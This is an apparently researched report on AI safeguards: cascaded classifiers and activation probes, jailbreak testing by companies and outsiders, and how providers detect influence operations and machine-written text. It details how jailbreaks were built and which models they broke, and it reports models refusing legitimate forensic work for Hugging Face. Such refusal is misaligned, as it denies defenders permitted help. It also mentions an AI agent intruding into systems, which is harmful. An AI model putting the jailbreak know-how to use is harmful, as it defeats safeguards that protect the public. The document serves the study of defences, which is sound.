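Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so it is wasteful to run an expensive classifier on all of them. The usual solution is a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens everything and passes only suspicious cases to a costlier one. The average cost per exchange is then:

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap classifier, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and p is the share of exchanges that the cheap one passes to the expensive one. Suppose the cheap classifier costs 1% as much to run as the guarded model, the expensive one costs 50% as much, and p is 5%. The total is 1% + 5% × 50% = 3.5% of the model's cost, compared with 50% for running the expensive classifier on every exchange.

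The first classifier, which uses less compute, can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because a flag triggers a closer check, not a refusal. Its misses are more serious because the better classifier never checks a harmful exchange that the first one passes, so the whole cascade's recall cannot be higher than the first stage's. Anthropic therefore set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data.

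In Anthropic's first cascade, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much to run as the expensive one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. That puts the total at about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the cost of running the expensive classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of this total, so large further savings required a much cheaper way to screen.

Anthropic found one in probes. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these activations as its input, where an ordinary classifier would take the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

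probability of harm = σ(w · x + b)

In this formula, x is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model already computes x to answer, so the only extra work is the multiplication and the sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running even the small 4B version of Gemma as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

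Training a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe scores every token. A conversation that ends with a request for nerve gas may begin with a greeting, and the probe shouldn't be trained to treat greetings as dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to address this. They averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word could not trigger it. They also gave most weight in training to the parts of the exchange that the probe scored as most harmful, which let it give low scores to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation.

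The finished system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The final score for those exchanges gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier a weight of 0.45. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a total of about 0.055 × c₂. That is one eighth of the earlier cascade's 0.43 × c₂, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

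Together, the probe and the text classifier also caught more attacks than either did alone. On about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, they agreed less often about which were the most suspicious than two text classifiers did. A probe therefore seems to be a way to get closer to the independent errors that a second check needs, using little compute. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifier did.

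### How the versions compare

Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions of the filter. They count a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack gets the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Version | Computing cost (old filter = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of live traffic refused |
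|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost column shows compute relative to the old filter, not to Claude, so the final system uses 3.5% as much compute as the old filter did. The worked example above also gave 3.5%, but as a share of the model's own compute, and the match is a coincidence. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's compute at roughly 1% of the guarded model's on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The two figures are consistent, since 3.5% of a filter that added 23.7% would be about 0.8%.

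Refusals fell by less than the 87% in Anthropic's summary. That figure compares the final system's 0.05% with 0.38%, an estimate from 5,000 conversations in the 2025 paper. The newer build of the old design refused only 0.073% of live traffic, which makes the drop about a third. The final system refuses slightly more than either of the versions in between.

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, the probe forwards about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges and the system refuses five. Even if every refusal was a mistake, the false positive rate could hardly be above 0.05%. Precision, the share of refusals that are correct, can't be calculated from this because nobody has published the base rate. If one exchange in 100,000 were a real attempt to get help with a weapon, and the filter caught every one, 49 of every 50 refusals would still be wrong. That may be acceptable for refusals, since users can rephrase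 their questions, but it would be a poor basis for banning people.

The table leaves little doubt that the filter became far cheaper to run. The filter probably also became harder to break, but the evidence for this is weaker because it rests on so few vulnerabilities. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the old filter, a result at least this favourable to it would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Anthropic also raised the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions between the earlier and later campaigns, which makes the results harder to compare.

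Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,736 hours. They had also found none for the two-stage version that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, though it is the best reason not to read too much into the absence of universal jailbreaks for the final system.

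### Filters at Google and OpenAI

Google now also runs probes on its Gemini models, informed by research on detecting requests for help with computer attacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Computer attacks are harder to filter for than chemical weapons, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers.

Kramár and colleagues compared their chosen probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model that they instructed to act as a classifier. The results varied greatly with the type of prompt.

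| Type of prompt | What the figure counts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless questions about security | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Plain requests for an attack | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
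| Attacks using published jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks that another AI had rewritten | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

Simpler probes had failed on the very long prompts, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in them, because a few harmful lines barely change an average over so much harmless code. Google's version instead averages scores over stretches of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. It worked on the long prompts even though Kramár and colleagues had trained it only on short ones. This is useful because training a probe on long prompts cost 22 times as much.

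Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars overlap. In calculating overall error, Kramár and colleagues count a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. A developer more worried about missed attacks would choose different thresholds, and perhaps a different probe.

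Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than text classifiers because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than its internal activity. Google's results only partly support this. The probe did well against published jailbreaks but badly against rewritten ones, and Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

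OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides only whether the content concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, which is easier than recognising an attack. A second classifier, which uses more compute, then examines any content the first one flags. The drawback is that the second classifier also has to examine harmless content on these subjects, such as biology students' homework, so for users with such interests p is high and the filter saves less compute.

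### False alarms fall on specialists

An average refusal rate also doesn't show which users are refused most. Google's probe wrongly flagged harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. Sharma and colleagues found that their filter's extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. Toxicologists and security engineers may therefore have harmless requests flagged or refused much more often than people who never ask about these subjects.

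*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, describes a case in which a false alarm hindered a defender. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its response team wanted to use AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The commercial models that the team tried first refused, and Hugging Face attributed the refusals to safeguards that mistook evidence of an attack for an attack. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own machines. Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models had refused, so the case does not show how often any one filter raises false alarms.

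### Tests by outsiders

Companies choose the questions, the prizes and the scoring when they test their own filters, which makes outside tests valuable. The British government's AI Security Institute has tested many leading models and found a way round the safeguards of every one, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But UK Tech News' *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reported that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about fortyfold, from minutes to several hours. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing carried out with most of the leading developers, Davies also described a 100% success rate and said the work had become much harder.

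The AI Security Institute also found large differences between companies. It attributed these mostly to how much effort and money each had put into its defences, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

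In July 2026, Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit FAR.AI, ran the same attacks on flagship models from four companies. They broke published jailbreak techniques into 67 components and recombined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 generated at random and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five subjects, such as biology or cyberattacks.

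| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

An attacker using FAR.AI's tools would have to spend an average of about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the other two models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one would cost more than $14,000, if one exists. Grok 4.5 resisted all the biological attacks, including ten that had been universal against its predecessor, Grok 4.3, but it did the same or worse than Grok 4.3 in the other four subjects.

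The two strongest models may still be vulnerable despite their zeros. By the rule of thumb given earlier for harmless accounts, no success in 1,000 random attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.3%. FAR.AI's components allow more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 of them might still work. Timm and colleagues also tested only fixed attacks, not those that adjust to a model's responses, which they describe as more powerful and more expensive. In a check against 600 responses labelled by people, their automatic grader missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as jailbreaks, so the true totals for Grok and Gemini are probably higher.

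The test also measures all of a company's defences together, including the model's own training to refuse, so it cannot show how much the filter contributed. Sharma and colleagues measured the two separately in 2025 by replaying a sample of their red-teamers' prompts. Against a model with no safety training, 16% of the prompts succeeded. Training the model to refuse reduced this only to 14%, while a classifier on the input reduced it to 2%, and adding one on the output reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low because many of the prompts had been toned down to get past the filter, but on this evidence the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

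Timm and colleagues credit the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI, using methods that other companies could copy. Until they do, an attacker blocked by one company's filter can take the same request to a company with a weaker one. Open-weight models are harder to protect, and the AI Security Institute reports less progress on them. The developer of an open-weight model can train it to refuse harmful requests, but whoever runs the model decides whether to add a filter.

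## How do AI companies find influence operations among their users?

Filters that check one exchange at a time do little against influence operations, because a political comment usually becomes harmful only when somebody uses it to deceive. One of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report came from a user in Kenya who asked Claude for tweets praising the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. A real supporter or the minister's press office might ask for such a tweet. This user asked for batches of exactly 50 over several sessions, and told Claude to make them read like spontaneous remarks from the public. Without that last instruction, a filter would have had almost nothing to catch. The same person used an identical routine to advertise shops, so even the batches could have looked like ordinary marketing work.

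Another operator, in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce false news for supporters of the Awami League, a party that lost power in 2024. A custom program requested the material in fixed sets of 15 headlines, three full stories and 15 image-generator prompts. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 sets. If the operator divided them evenly, each account produced only three or four sets, which is much less suspicious than 29 accounts requesting the same package.

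Nobody would notice that by reading conversations one by one. Anthropic's tools for summarising and grouping conversations should help most here. A summary reduces a long exchange to a few lines, and grouping puts similar requests side by side even when they come from different accounts.

### From a signal to a ban

Anthropic and OpenAI follow much the same process. After a signal draws attention to an account, investigators read its history and search the public internet for its output. They then judge who is behind the operation, ban the accounts and share what they have learned.

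The first signal may come from software or from outside the company. Two of Anthropic's nine cases began with tips, one from OpenAI about the Kenyan case and one from All Eyes on Wagner about a case in the Central African Republic. Anthropic credits two more to "internal detections" and the other five to its own investigations, so it is unclear how many of the nine an AI system noticed first. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case the company named "No Bell", in which a lead from Meta prompted it to look into a user, probably Russian, who wrote about African politics.

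Investigators then compare the company's private records with public posts. In an operation OpenAI calls "Fish Food", a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network, generated batches of short English comments. Investigators found exact matches on X and Telegram, posted by accounts with no declared connection to Rybar. An exact match is good evidence of where a text came from, but OpenAI could not establish how the comments got from ChatGPT to those accounts.

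Deciding who is responsible takes more judgement, and the companies express different degrees of confidence. Anthropic linked one network to officials of the United Arab Emirates with "high confidence". A planning file in that case named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. In the Bangladeshi case, Anthropic found no proof that the Awami League had directed or paid for the false stories.

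After banning an operation, Anthropic builds automatic detectors for its patterns of behavior in case the operator comes back. It also gives other companies and researchers indicators, such as web addresses and account names, that they can search for in their own data.

AI therefore seems to be used mostly at the start of the process, to pick out suspicious activity, and at the end, to block familiar patterns. In between, people do much of the searching and apparently make the judgements. OpenAI's February report, for example, mentions manual searches of social media, though investigators also use AI tools.

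### Caught by their own paperwork

The most revealing case in OpenAI's February report was a campaign whose public posts did not appear to come from ChatGPT. In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning an operation against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia and who soon became prime minister. The plan included sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents and stirring up anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused to help. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

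The report listed hashtags that the campaign had launched, which investigators could check. One was a rare Japanese phrase meaning "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI found it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed links to the far right. One X account that used the hashtag in November had spent several days in January insulting Teacher Li, a Chinese dissident whom the user also described harassing. Another prompt mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall". The same words were the logo of a site that OpenAI had tied to a Chinese network in 2024.

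Hardly anyone saw the campaign. No video on one of its YouTube channels had more than four views, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. The user also recorded that fewer than 150 of their unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (below 0.3%) drew over 300 shares or comments.

However, some of the work the user described needed no audience. Operators claimed to have provoked a dissident named Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. They also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that looked like his, so that people searching for him would find the copies. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, but it found that X had restricted Hui's account and that several imitations appeared above it in search results. The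 operators also said they had made a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for another dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported on exactly this kind of death rumour in 2023.

ChatGPT's refusal did not stop the operation against Takaichi or end the user's access. If OpenAI had closed the account at once, it would not have received the status report. A provider that waits may learn much more about an operation, but it keeps serving the operator.

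Office work has exposed other operations too. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts that had ChatGPT write and edit work reports, which revealed how the group tried to avoid discovery. In the Central African case, the operator used Anthropic's model, Claude, to draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to recommend which staff to fire. The operators of three Iranian state-aligned operations hid their location with foreign phone numbers but named their own institutions in conversation with Claude.

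The operators of the Russian operation "Dark Clark" gave themselves away in a similar manner. They seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) adds that these reports covered pay scales and hiring and firing decisions at the Social Research Center, a supposed think tank whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI concluded that the Russian group probably controlled the centre. An observer or employee would have had no reason to set its wages. The operation is named after Mia Clark, an AI-made persona who was presented as the centre's leader.

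Dark Clark also made fake audio recordings. In one, a Ukrainian consul appeared to insult Ecuadorians. In another, released in May 2026 during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied this.

OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a particular Russian agency, but it noted that the operators had asked about Politology, a successor to the Wagner mercenary group, far more often than about any other Russian organisation. Anthropic had separately linked its Central African operator to Politology. The overlap suggests a link between Dark Clark and Politology, but people also ask chatbots about organisations they do not belong to.

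OpenAI announced an Iranian case, "Bogus Bylines", on the same day. The operators invented at least seven journalists and offered articles on the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. Nearly 100 articles appeared in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a commercial firm's work for a client, but it named neither.

### Clues outside the chat

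The International Burke Institute's website contained clues besides its copied articles. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and Germans call the coalition the traffic-light coalition after its parties' colours. OpenAI inferred that the article was a machine translation from a Slavic language. The site also credited a piece on migration to an Australian professor of food science. A related Telegram channel that posed as American promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

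The operators had told ChatGPT to remove from their posts any sign that they were Russian. The slip about the coalition appeared in an article that ChatGPT had not written. As operators use good models for more of their text, investigators will probably find fewer such clues and depend more on account records.

Despite having plenty of evidence, OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to a handful of real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions.

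Anthropic relied more on technical traces when it found that LKM Company, a French advertising agency, was behind about 70 fake news sites. Each site looked like an independent local newsroom, with invented reporters and a matching X account. But they all ran from a single hosting set-up that led back to one Claude customer, who always requested articles in the same rigid format. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

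The network rewrote the same news story with opposite political slants for different readers, which suggested that LKM was working for paying clients rather than for a cause of its own. Anthropic saw signs of a client with an interest in the Congolese conflict, but could not identify one. The evidence for such a client is mixed. Only 318 of at least 8,913 articles, under 4%, were about Congo, but the network's Congolese news account was its most popular at the time, and most of the fake personas that followed the network's X accounts in the first weeks had ties to Congo.

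### How far did the operations reach?

Both companies rate an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure published by the Brookings Institution. In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. Category Two typically covers operations that use several platforms but don't spread beyond their own accounts. In Category Three, there are signs that real communities on several platforms have picked up the material, and in Category Four, it has reached mainstream media. Anthropic looks for broad public attention or an effect on policy before rating an operation above Category Three.

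The table gives the companies' ratings for eight operations. One of them, "Trolling Stone", which OpenAI described in February, defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina, and attacked the local edition of *Rolling Stone* for its reporting on him.

| Operation | Evidence about its audience | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Kenyan tweets | Nothing beyond fake accounts and local influencers on one platform | 1 |
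| LKM's news sites | At least 8,913 articles, most with little visible response | 2 |
| Burke Institute | Few views for typical posts; linked Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |
| Fish Food | One post with more than 150,000 views; no mainstream coverage found | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone | Single-digit reactions on Facebook; some articles on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
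| Bogus Bylines | Nearly 100 published articles, often with few comments or reactions | 4 |
| Central African radio | Daily broadcasts on FM radio | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Fact-checks and official denials | 5 |

The scale records the kind of outlet an operation got into, not how many people it reached. Trolling Stone ranks above Fish Food because news sites carried some of its articles, although a single Fish Food post probably had more views than everything Trolling Stone put on Facebook. An article that few people read and a daily radio programme can both be rated Four. Still, outsiders can usually check whether a newspaper printed something, but seldom how many people believed it.

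Counts of views and followers are also easy to fake. The platform behind the Malaysian network described earlier let its users choose how many artificial views to send to each target, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards displayed millions of views for a senior official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures.

None of the scale's categories measures persuasion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The scale also fits harassment poorly, because an operation that frightens one dissident into silence may have no audience. OpenAI did not assign the Chinese case a category.

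Fish Food offers unusually direct evidence about what makes a post spread. Its operator generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by a factor of about 725. Six tweets are not a proper experiment, and the operator may have given the best one to the biggest account. But the same model wrote all six from the same prompt, so the quality of the AI is unlikely to explain much of the gap in views.

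Anthropic also found the widest genuine reach where state media distributed the material, including by radio and television. According to NPR, OpenAI found that planting stories in established outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did. This limits what a provider can achieve, because banning an operator takes away its writing assistance but doesn't stop a radio station from broadcasting the material.

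### What the reports can and cannot prove

The reports are good evidence that governments and private firms use commercial chatbots for covert influence, and that providers can catch some of these operations. But they cover only operations that somebody found, so they don't show what share of all operations providers catch.

Biologists face a similar problem when they estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked. Two AI providers could use the same method to estimate how many operations use both their models. Suppose OpenAI found 20 of these and Anthropic found 15, with five on both lists. OpenAI would have found five of Anthropic's 15, which suggests that its recall is one third and that there are about 60 operations in total. But this calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, and the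 companies give each other tips, as in the Kenyan case. Both companies are also more likely to find conspicuous operations, which would make recall look higher than it is.

Companies publish only some of the cases they know about. Anthropic says it chose the "most notable and novel" activity. Johnson reports that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above One or Two on the Breakout Scale, yet all six that OpenAI rated in its February, August and October 2026 reports got at least a Three. Readers who took the published cases as typical would overestimate how far most campaigns spread.

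Careless operators are probably overrepresented among the known cases too. Many of the best cases depend on people who wrote their staff reports, contracts or plans in the same chatbot, where the provider could read them. A more disciplined group would use the chatbot only for short comments and write its internal documents elsewhere. The provider would then have much less evidence and might mistake the group for a marketing agency.

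Anthropic gives early detection as one reason why so many operations found no audience, an explanation that fits some cases better than others. The Malaysian network had little time to grow, since its fake news site dates from May 2026 and Anthropic's report covers bans up to August. LKM's sites were already publishing in September 2025, and the report covers bans from December 2025 onwards, so they ran for at least eleven weeks. Anthropic says it disrupted LKM early, before the network could build a real audience, but the sites had published thousands of articles in about 20 languages, and a lack of interest from readers may be the better explanation.

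The Chinese campaign against Takaichi is a clearer test, because OpenAI's ban cannot explain the campaign's low reach. The posts did not appear to come from ChatGPT, and the campaign ran after ChatGPT had refused to help plan it. Either the platforms removed its accounts quickly enough to limit its reach, or the material was dull, or both.

The companies also have an interest in what they report. A provider looks vigilant when it reports many bans, and its product looks safer when it adds that the banned operations had little effect. OpenAI published a rating of Five for Dark Clark, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that it reports only harmless cases. For its June 2026 report, however, OpenAI investigated campaigns that targeted its own business by attacking AI data centres and spreading false claims about ChatGPT. It described the wider argument about AI and technology policy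 as a "legitimate debate", but opponents of data centres could reasonably worry that others will use the findings to dismiss them as foreign agents.

Outsiders can check part of the evidence. Anyone can visit a fake news site or search for a rare hashtag, and journalists and fact-checkers had independently documented several of the activities the companies described. But only the provider can see the prompts, which usually contain the evidence of intent. Wider access for outside researchers would help, though users would lose some privacy.

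### Several models, or none that a provider can see

Many operators use models from more than one company, so each provider sees only part of the operation, and that part may look harmless. The user in the No Bell case asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. The Bangladeshi operator probably took Claude's image prompts to another model too, since Claude could not generate images.

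A banned operator can also switch to another company's AI. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an influence operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to an actor whose accounts OpenAI had banned in 2024 in a case it called "A2Z". OpenAI made the connection only because Anthropic had published enough detail.

Open-weight models leave providers with no records to share. The Chinese user's reports described such models being used systematically for tasks including monitoring, profiling, translation and writing content. In one monthly report, the user claimed that teams in their province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese language models. OpenAI could not verify the claim. It mainly saw the user editing reports about work done with other tools.

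Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in a September New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, that Iran, China and groups in Israel had built AI agents on freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with posts about politics. American officials, who spoke anonymously, called it one of the first times that agents running on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse.

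The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in big cities and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. They had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year, according to a republished version of the Times article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). That is more than most fake accounts in the providers' reports attracted, although some of the followers may also have been fake. Officials and researchers described the campaigns as crude.

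One of the Israeli campaigns shows how much harder it is to establish intent without a provider's records. Investigators traced it to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. Its agents commented on Israel's coming election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. An American official said that the agents had created thousands of accounts. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, disputed this account, according to The Jerusalem Post. He said that the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and had handed them to agents running on DeepSeek to study how people could misuse models with weak safeguards. He denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns. The posts are consistent with either account, since a researcher testing the agents and a contractor practising for a client might both post on two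 sides of an election. In a case like Dark Clark, investigators could look for evidence of intent in the operators' own reports.

The move to open-weight models is incomplete. The Chinese user apparently had access to DeepSeek and Qwen but still brought reports to ChatGPT, perhaps because it was better at editing or more convenient. But the trend makes the providers' statistics harder to interpret. If OpenAI and Anthropic report fewer influence operations next year, operators may have given up or switched to downloaded models. Social media companies, security researchers and US intelligence uncovered the accounts that the Times described.

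## Can software tell machine-written posts from human ones?

When an operator runs a downloaded model, outsiders cannot read the prompts. AI-text detectors use only the posts, which anyone can read. Detectors differ mainly in how much their users need to know about the model that may have written the text.

### How the detectors work

To build a trained classifier, developers collect texts by people and texts by language models, label both, and train a smaller language model to tell them apart. The classifier can pick up any difference between the two collections, including ones nobody thought to look for. But it learns the habits of particular models. According to *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), developers must retrain such a detector for each new language model to get reliable results.

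A statistical test needs no labelled examples. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and it mostly picks likely ones. People make odder choices. The test therefore runs a text through a language model and averages how surprising each token was:

entropy = −(1/N) × Σ log P(token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of this entropy. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) measured an average entropy of 2.14 for Czech texts by GPT-4o and 3.30 for human texts, mostly from newspapers and magazines. These correspond to perplexities of about 8.5 and 27. A perplexity of 27 is equivalent to choosing among 27 equally likely tokens at each step.

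But human writing also varies. Wikipedia articles by people averaged 2.4, and thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34. A threshold halfway between the first two figures would wrongly flag most of them. Users of a statistical test therefore have to set the threshold for the kind of text they are checking. Most of these tests also work best with probabilities from the model that generated the text, but outsiders usually have to use probabilities from another model.

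A watermark is a pattern deliberately added to text as a model generates it. In one popular design, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a green and a red list at each step, based on the previous token, and the model favours green tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone who knows the rule can detect it by counting the green tokens. Sadasivan and colleagues report that this design caught 99.8% of AI texts in a test against news articles, at a false positive rate of 1%.

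The pattern is hard to detect in short posts. Suppose that half the vocabulary is green at each step and that the model picks a green token 70% of the time. A 200-token text would have about 140 green tokens, and fewer than one human text in ten million would have at least that many by chance. A 20-token post would have about 14, and one human post in 17 would have at least that many by chance.

| Detector | What it looks for | What its user needs |
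|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier | Any learned difference between human and machine text | Labelled examples, ideally from the generating model |
| Statistical test | Unusually predictable wording | Probabilities from the generating model or a similar one, and a suitable threshold |
| Watermark | A pattern added during writing | The secret rule, and a generating model that applied it |

An influence operation can choose a model without a watermark. Rewording the text can also erase a watermark, and Sadasivan and colleagues found that a person can write text that falsely sets off the detector. A model provider can also store its model's answers and search them for a match with a suspicious post, much as Goldstein and Lohn proposed, but this means keeping users' conversations.

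### Two failures in 2023

OpenAI released a trained classifier in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (OpenAI, 2023) reported that the classifier caught 26% of the AI texts in a difficult English test set and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. A flag therefore roughly tripled the odds that a machine had written a text. The company called the tool very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, several times the length of an ordinary tweet. It withdrew the tool that July because of low accuracy.

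*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) tested detection software on a real network of bots. Yang and Menczer found the network by searching Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests, which some operators had posted by accident. Some of the accounts kept linking to the same three dubious websites. Those links led to 1,140 accounts, which they named "fox8" after one of the sites. The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency.

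Botometer, an established tool that scores accounts on more than 1,000 features, detected almost none of the accounts in the network. GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, did no better, giving scores near zero even to the tweets in which ChatGPT had identified itself as an AI.

OpenAI's classifier showed more promise on individual tweets. Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account and chose the threshold that best separated the bots from 1,140 human accounts. The same threshold flagged 815 of 1,986 random Twitter accounts (41%). They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, which can score higher than the bots' average of 57.7. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60.

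### Better detectors, but only for familiar models

Detectors have improved a great deal since then, at least when their developers know which model wrote the text. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested how much detection depends on that knowledge. To imitate an operator faking public support for a cause, the study used 11,000 real tweets from before March 2022 on 11 divisive topics, including abortion and Brexit. GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each tweet. Four language models then wrote new tweets to fit the summaries, as did versions of the same models given extra training (fine-tuning) on unrelated tweets by real people. Tweets produced by other methods brought the collection to 505,159 AI posts.

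People wrote half the tweets in each test, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table shows the accuracy for tweets by GPT-4o.

| Detector | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on tweets by the same version | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars, a statistical test, with its standard threshold | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

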